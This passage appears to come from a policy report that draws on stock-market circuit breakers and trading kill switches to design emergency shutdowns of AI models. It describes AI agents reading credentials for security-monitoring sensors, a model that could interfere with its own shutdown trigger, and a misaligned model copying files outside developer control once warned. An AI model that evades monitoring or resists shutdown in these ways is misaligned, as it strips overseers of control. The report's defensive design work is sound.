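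An automatic trigger removes the temptation to delay a shutdown, but the AI system it monitors might interfere with it. In July the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, Axios reported. There is no report that they used the credentials to keep the tool from detecting them, but a more persistent system might have tried.

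False alarms also matter more when no person reviews them. If the alarm in the earlier example could stop a model by itself, it would do so needlessly three or four times a year. That would probably be too often for a hospital that relied on a public model, though a research team could tolerate it in a hacking test.

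## Which halt designs reduce the risk of backfire

Stock exchanges have changed their trading halt rules many times since 1988, usually after a bad trading day exposed a fault. These changes are the best available evidence on how to design a shutdown order, but exchanges often made several at once, so it is hard to tell which changes helped.

### How far apart to set the thresholds

China's two thresholds in January 2016 were only 2 percentage points apart, while the gaps in the US rule revised in 2012 are 6 and 7 points. An earlier US rule had a gap almost as narrow as China's when that rule first stopped trading, in October 1997.

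| Rule | Thresholds | First gap | Days that reached the first threshold | Days that also reached the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5%, 7.1% | 2.6 points | 1 | 1 |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 7% | 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| US, March 2020 | 7%, 13%, 20% | 6 points | 4 | 0 |

A rush to sell may have helped carry prices across the narrow gaps, but a wide gap is useful even if no magnet effect exists, because prices are less likely to reach the second threshold. On the four days in March 2020, the index fell as much as 1.0, 2.6, 5.2 and 2.8 percentage points beyond the 7 percent threshold. If the second threshold had been at 9 percent, the same prices would have reached it on three of those days. If it had also closed the market for the day, as China's did, investors would have missed the recovery on 18 March, when the index finished only 5.2 percent down.

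According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry concluded after 1997 that the low thresholds, the narrow gap between them and the early close may all have added to the selling. Exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent, which were too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent. The current levels are a compromise.

De Jonge (2016), in *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, argued that China needed more gradual stages and that a 5 percent threshold was possibly too low for such a volatile market. The low threshold seems the more important problem, because adding stages narrows the gaps between thresholds unless the last one also moves. From 1962 to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below its previous close on 16 days, whereas China's index repeatedly moved 5 percent or more in 2015 alone.

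Fixed thresholds can also become too low over time. The first US threshold, a fall of 250 points in the Dow, was a 12 percent drop in 1988 but only 4.5 percent by July 1996, because share prices had risen. The US House bill on AI has a similar weakness, because its yearly updates would not cover the $100 million damage threshold in its definition of an incident. As more of the economy uses AI, that sum will represent a relatively smaller accident.

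For AI, spacing would mean requiring clearly worse evidence for each harsher step. Suppose a developer throttles a model after suspicious behaviour and shuts it down only after confirmed harm. Customers would have some reason to think a shutdown might not follow throttling. If almost the same evidence justified both steps, customers would see throttling as a sign that a shutdown was close and rush to finish their work. Officials should also avoid treating a surge in use after the first step as a sign of danger, since the first step may have caused it.

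### Fewer unnecessary halts in single stocks

Whether trading in a single stock pauses depends on its reference price, the recent price around which the exchanges set a band of permitted prices. At one time, a stock that nobody traded in its opening auction could start the day with a poor reference price, hit the edge of its band and pause although nothing unusual had happened.

The exchanges corrected this in the tenth amendment to their plan for price bands. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75 percent. The decrease was larger in the first half hour of trading, when a bad opening price would do the most damage, so calmer markets probably don't explain the decrease. Most of the earlier pauses seem to have been false alarms caused by a bad measurement.

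The bands caused other false alarms. They were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, and when they narrowed at 9:45 a.m., some stocks paused for reasons unrelated to volatility. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) ended the double width at the opening. The drawback was that, based on past data, stocks could hit the narrower bands four times as often. The exchanges expected traders to adapt and promised to check whether they did.

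A developer could make the same mistake by tightening its monitoring just after an incident. Alarms would become more frequent even if the model behaved as before, and officials might think the danger was growing.

The 15-second wait before a pause works well. The SEC noted that more than 90 percent of stocks that reach the edge of their band move away from it within five seconds, so pausing immediately would cause at least ten times as many pauses. During the wait, the band still blocks trades at extreme prices. AI developers could copy this by holding an agent's outgoing actions for a few seconds while a second monitor checks an alarm. That would delay ordinary customers slightly, but it would block a dangerous action before anyone had decided whether to stop the agent.

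Price bands can still fail if the starting price is wrong. On 24 January 2023 a technical fault led the New York Stock Exchange to start trading 2,824 securities without opening auctions, according to Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). Each security's first trade set its price band, but no band limited that trade. About 84 of the securities then paused. An AI monitor would have the same flaw if its baseline for normal behavior came from a model that was already misbehaving.

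### Who restarts trading, and how

After the disorder of August 2015, exchanges changed how they reopened a paused stock. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes after the pause began, even if the stock's main exchange had not reopened it. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), the other exchanges must wait for the main exchange's auction, and nobody may trade the stock without a price band. If a technical fault prevents the main exchange from reopening the stock, the others may resume trading, with price bands three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

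The exchange also now extends the pause and widens the permitted price range every five minutes if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within it, as NYSE explained to traders. Suppose panic has pushed a fund worth $66 down to $60, and the range starts at 5 percent and grows by 5 points with each extension. The range would reach $63 at first and $66 after one extension. The fund could then return to its proper price after one longer pause, whereas under the 1 percent limit of August 2015 it could have needed ten auctions.

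The market-wide halts of March 2020 were the first serious test of this method. The MWCB Working Group found that exchange-traded products whose reopening auctions used it were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes than those on Nasdaq, which didn't yet use it to reopen after market-wide halts. The comparison is imperfect because different exchanges list different products, but Nasdaq has since adopted the method.

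After the same halts, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange agreed to reopen share-index futures five minutes before shares, to give share traders a price to guide them. An AI developer could similarly restore a model first to a few customers it monitors closely. But it would need to control the restart on every platform, because a model that came back on one before the fix was ready would attract everyone waiting for it. Fable 5, for example, was available through several cloud companies as well as Anthropic.

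### How long a halt should last

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 195 five-minute pauses on Nasdaq with large price moves in the same stocks before the US introduced such pauses. Compared with those price moves, volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause and about twice as high in the half hour after it. But the pauses had benefits. Traders offered to buy and sell more shares beforehand, and more than half of the orders they placed during a pause were still there when trading resumed, which suggests they were using the time to find a realistic price.

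The study attributes the higher volatility before a pause to a magnet effect and concludes that having a pause matters more than its length. The magnet explanation is doubtful because whether a stock pauses depends on its price over the previous five minutes, so traders could hardly have seen a particular pause coming half an hour ahead. The comparison moves could also be as small as 5 percent, while a pause required a 10 percent move until 2013, so some of the extra volatility may reflect bigger shocks.

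*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) reports more favourable results from Tokyo, where pauses reduced volatility, especially in less frequently traded stocks. Hautsch and Horvath left out thinly traded stocks because they needed plenty of data around each pause, so both studies could be right about the stocks they covered. The Tokyo pauses helped less when a volatile stock had been falling, especially if the whole market was falling too.

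*Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compared German trading pauses of at least two minutes with Spanish ones of at least five. Pauses lowered volatility but made shares harder to trade afterwards, and the shorter ones worked better. By contrast, the earlier *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) found that volatility rose after halts of all lengths, but rose less when trading didn't resume until the next day.

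The evidence doesn't support one ideal length for a halt. A short halt gives people less reason to rush beforehand, but it needs to last long enough for them to learn something. Traders can do that in minutes by watching orders arrive. Engineers may need days to find out why a model misbehaved, so a 15-minute AI shutdown would usually be pointless. A government could reduce uncertainty about how long a shutdown will last by making each order expire after, say, three days unless an official renewed it and gave reasons. Customers would then know when the next decision was due. The House bill has no such limit.

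### Whether to publish the threshold

In the study by Clapham and colleagues, the German exchange kept its thresholds secret and the Spanish one published them. The researchers found that this made no difference to how well the pauses worked, perhaps because traders could estimate the secret thresholds from past trades. The result is weak evidence about AI, because frontier model shutdowns are so rare that customers couldn't work out a secret threshold from experience.

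In *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, urged exchanges to explain publicly how their halts work so that investors know what to expect. It also described a study of the Egyptian market in which investors rushed to sell as prices neared the threshold for a halt. Both points could apply to AI, since the information that lets a hospital prepare for a shutdown could also help someone else act before it.

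A government could reduce this conflict by publishing the procedure but not the live evidence about a particular model. Customers would know which steps were possible, who could order them, which services would keep running and how they would regain access, but not whether an alarm had just gone off. In March 2020, investors in money market funds could see both the threshold and each fund's daily distance from it, and they needed both to judge which fund to leave first.

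Secrecy would leave the developer's staff and some officials knowing more than everyone else, and a leak would help only those who heard it. Secrecy would also make it harder to tell whether an official had acted fairly. The evidence could be published after the emergency to make this easier to judge, except where it would teach someone how to repeat an attack.

### Kill switches at trading firms

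The closest legal precedent for an AI shutdown capability is the regulation of firms that trade by computer. The US market access rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above set limits, but it doesn't explicitly require a single off switch. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 do require one, which they call "kill functionality". Under these rules, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader or client, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest.

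The strongest case for such a switch is Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the update revived an old routine that kept sending orders after filling the customer's request. It made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made them malfunction too.

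Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the losses built up evenly, cutting off all its orders after five minutes would have limited the damage to about $50 million. Staff could have done this without understanding the fault. Instead, they tried to fix it while the system was running, which made it worse.

But the US rule already applied to Knight. In 2013, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the company $12 million for inadequate controls. A legal duty to keep a shutdown capability may likewise do little unless someone checks that the capability works.

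There appears to be no public count of how often firms use kill switches, so the evidence comes from a few accidents. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion. British regulators found that automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The automatic controls were ordinary limits, not a firm-wide kill switch, but the case shows the value of controls that work before anyone notices a mistake.

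The precedent fits AI developers well in that they also need to trace each action to an account or agent. It fits less well because a trading firm's customers can usually send their orders to another broker when the firm stops, while a developer's switch could interrupt work that customers can't quickly move. Neither switch undoes past actions. For example, cancelling Knight's remaining orders would still have left it owning billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

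### Milder steps than a shutdown

Most of the milder steps in the House bill have precedents in normal operations, though not under emergency government orders.

| Measure | Main weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | The user may open another or switch provider | Routine |
| Block one capability | It stops some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones | Anthropic did this to bring back Fable 5 |
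| Throttle the model | One request may be enough to do harm | Routine for managing demand, untested as an emergency order |
| Return to an earlier version | It may share the fault | OpenAI did this in April 2025 |
| Require customers to have a fallback | The fallback may not work on the day | EU law requires something similar of financial firms |
| Rehearse a shutdown with customers | Practice interrupts real work | Routine in markets, apparently only a proposal for AI |
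| Set conditions for restoring service in advance | Officials can't foresee every case | Automatic in markets, only a proposal for AI |

Suspending an account does the least harm to everyone else, so it should usually come first if investigators know who is responsible. If they don't, suspension can be slow. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude for hacking, and it spent about ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them.

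Blocking one capability makes more sense when any user might exploit the same weakness. Anthropic did this with its new classifier for Fable 5, but the model didn't return until 19 days after the US order. In an emergency, a developer would probably have to start with a much cruder block, such as refusing all requests to write code that exploits a software flaw, and make it more precise later. Until then, security staff who defend hospitals would lose some help, but less than in a full shutdown.

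Throttling is most useful against harm that builds up through many small actions. At a tenth of their speed, OpenAI's agents would have taken about 29 actions an hour against Hugging Face instead of 290, giving responders ten times as long before the agents reached the same point. Throttling would do little against someone who needs a single answer, such as the missing step in making a weapon. Slowing every customer equally would also be wasteful if only some accounts look suspicious.

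If a fault is new, a developer can keep the service running by returning to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and restored the previous version. OpenAI said the full switch took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. That was acceptable for flattery but would be slow in an emergency. A developer that kept the earlier version running on spare chips could switch faster, but those chips cost money and could otherwise be used to serve customers.

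These steps could go wrong in a different way, because a Secretary who could throttle a model might do that instead of ordering a necessary shutdown, just to avoid criticism. The steps are therefore safest with a time limit, so that someone must decide whether to lift the restriction or impose a harsher one.

### Fallbacks, rehearsals and the restart

Customers may be better placed than developers to arrange a fallback, because they know which of their tasks can't wait. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. This is a useful model for hospitals and power companies that rely on AI, but exit plans often provide for an orderly move over several months. After a sudden shutdown, staff need a replacement they can start using within minutes.

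Rehearsals can show whether a halt procedure works. US markets test their circuit breakers four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening on the morning after a full-day closure. The MWCB Working Group reports that the exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month the index came closer to such a closure than it had in decades. The group also recommended that important trading firms join at least one test a year and confirm that they can handle the messages that stop and restart trading.

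An AI developer could rehearse a shutdown by withdrawing one model from volunteer customers for an hour at an agreed time. The exercise would find people who didn't know they depended on the model, and programs whose fallback no longer existed. The British proposal on data centres would have required emergency exercises, but only for the operators. The House bill doesn't mention rehearsals, but it requires the Department of Homeland Security to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting down a model, which could include rehearsals.

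Customers also need to know what will happen to unfinished work. When the US market closed early in October 1997, brokers were unsure what to do with the orders they still held. SEC staff later told them to keep most orders until trading resumed, unless the customer had said otherwise, but to cancel those meant for that day's closing price. AI developers could adopt a similar rule. After a three-day shutdown, a system can still carry out a request to summarise a document, but an agent shouldn't buy something at a price its owner approved before the shutdown.

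### How much warning to give

Some dependent systems most need advance warning of a shutdown when giving it is most dangerous. An hour's notice gives a hospital time to switch to its fallback and an agent time to close a gap in a firewall. It also gives a criminal time to finish a theft, or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) time to copy files to a computer outside the developer's control. The House bill doesn't guarantee any warning.

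Suppose a sudden shutdown would do 40 units of harm to dependent systems, and an hour's warning would reduce this by 30, to 10. If a hostile user or misaligned model could do 200 units of harm in that hour, the warning is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below 15 percent (30 ÷ 200).

The developer can improve these odds by restricting the model before warning anyone. Suspending suspicious accounts and blocking agents from running commands on other people's computers might reduce the possible harm in that hour from 200 to 40. The warning would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was below 75 percent. The block would immediately interrupt some legitimate work, reducing the benefit of the warning, but a hospital using the model to read and write text could carry on while it switched.

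The right amount of notice therefore depends on the source of the danger:

| Source of danger | Immediate step | Notice to others |
|---|---|---|
| One known account | Suspend it | None needed, because their service continues |
| A jailbreak that anyone could use | Block the affected capability | A short warning before any wider shutdown |
| A model acting on its own | Stop its agents and cut its access to other systems | After the stop, unless text-only use is clearly safe |

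A warning is hardest to give in the last case, because a developer can't easily warn people without also warning the model. Many customers use agents to read their email, so some of those agents would see a message that the service will stop in an hour before a person did. The developer could telephone a hospital, but not millions of customers. It could arrange in advance for essential services to keep a separate, older model running, so that their staff would need no warning. Each service would have to pay for that model and practise using it even in years when nothing went wrong.
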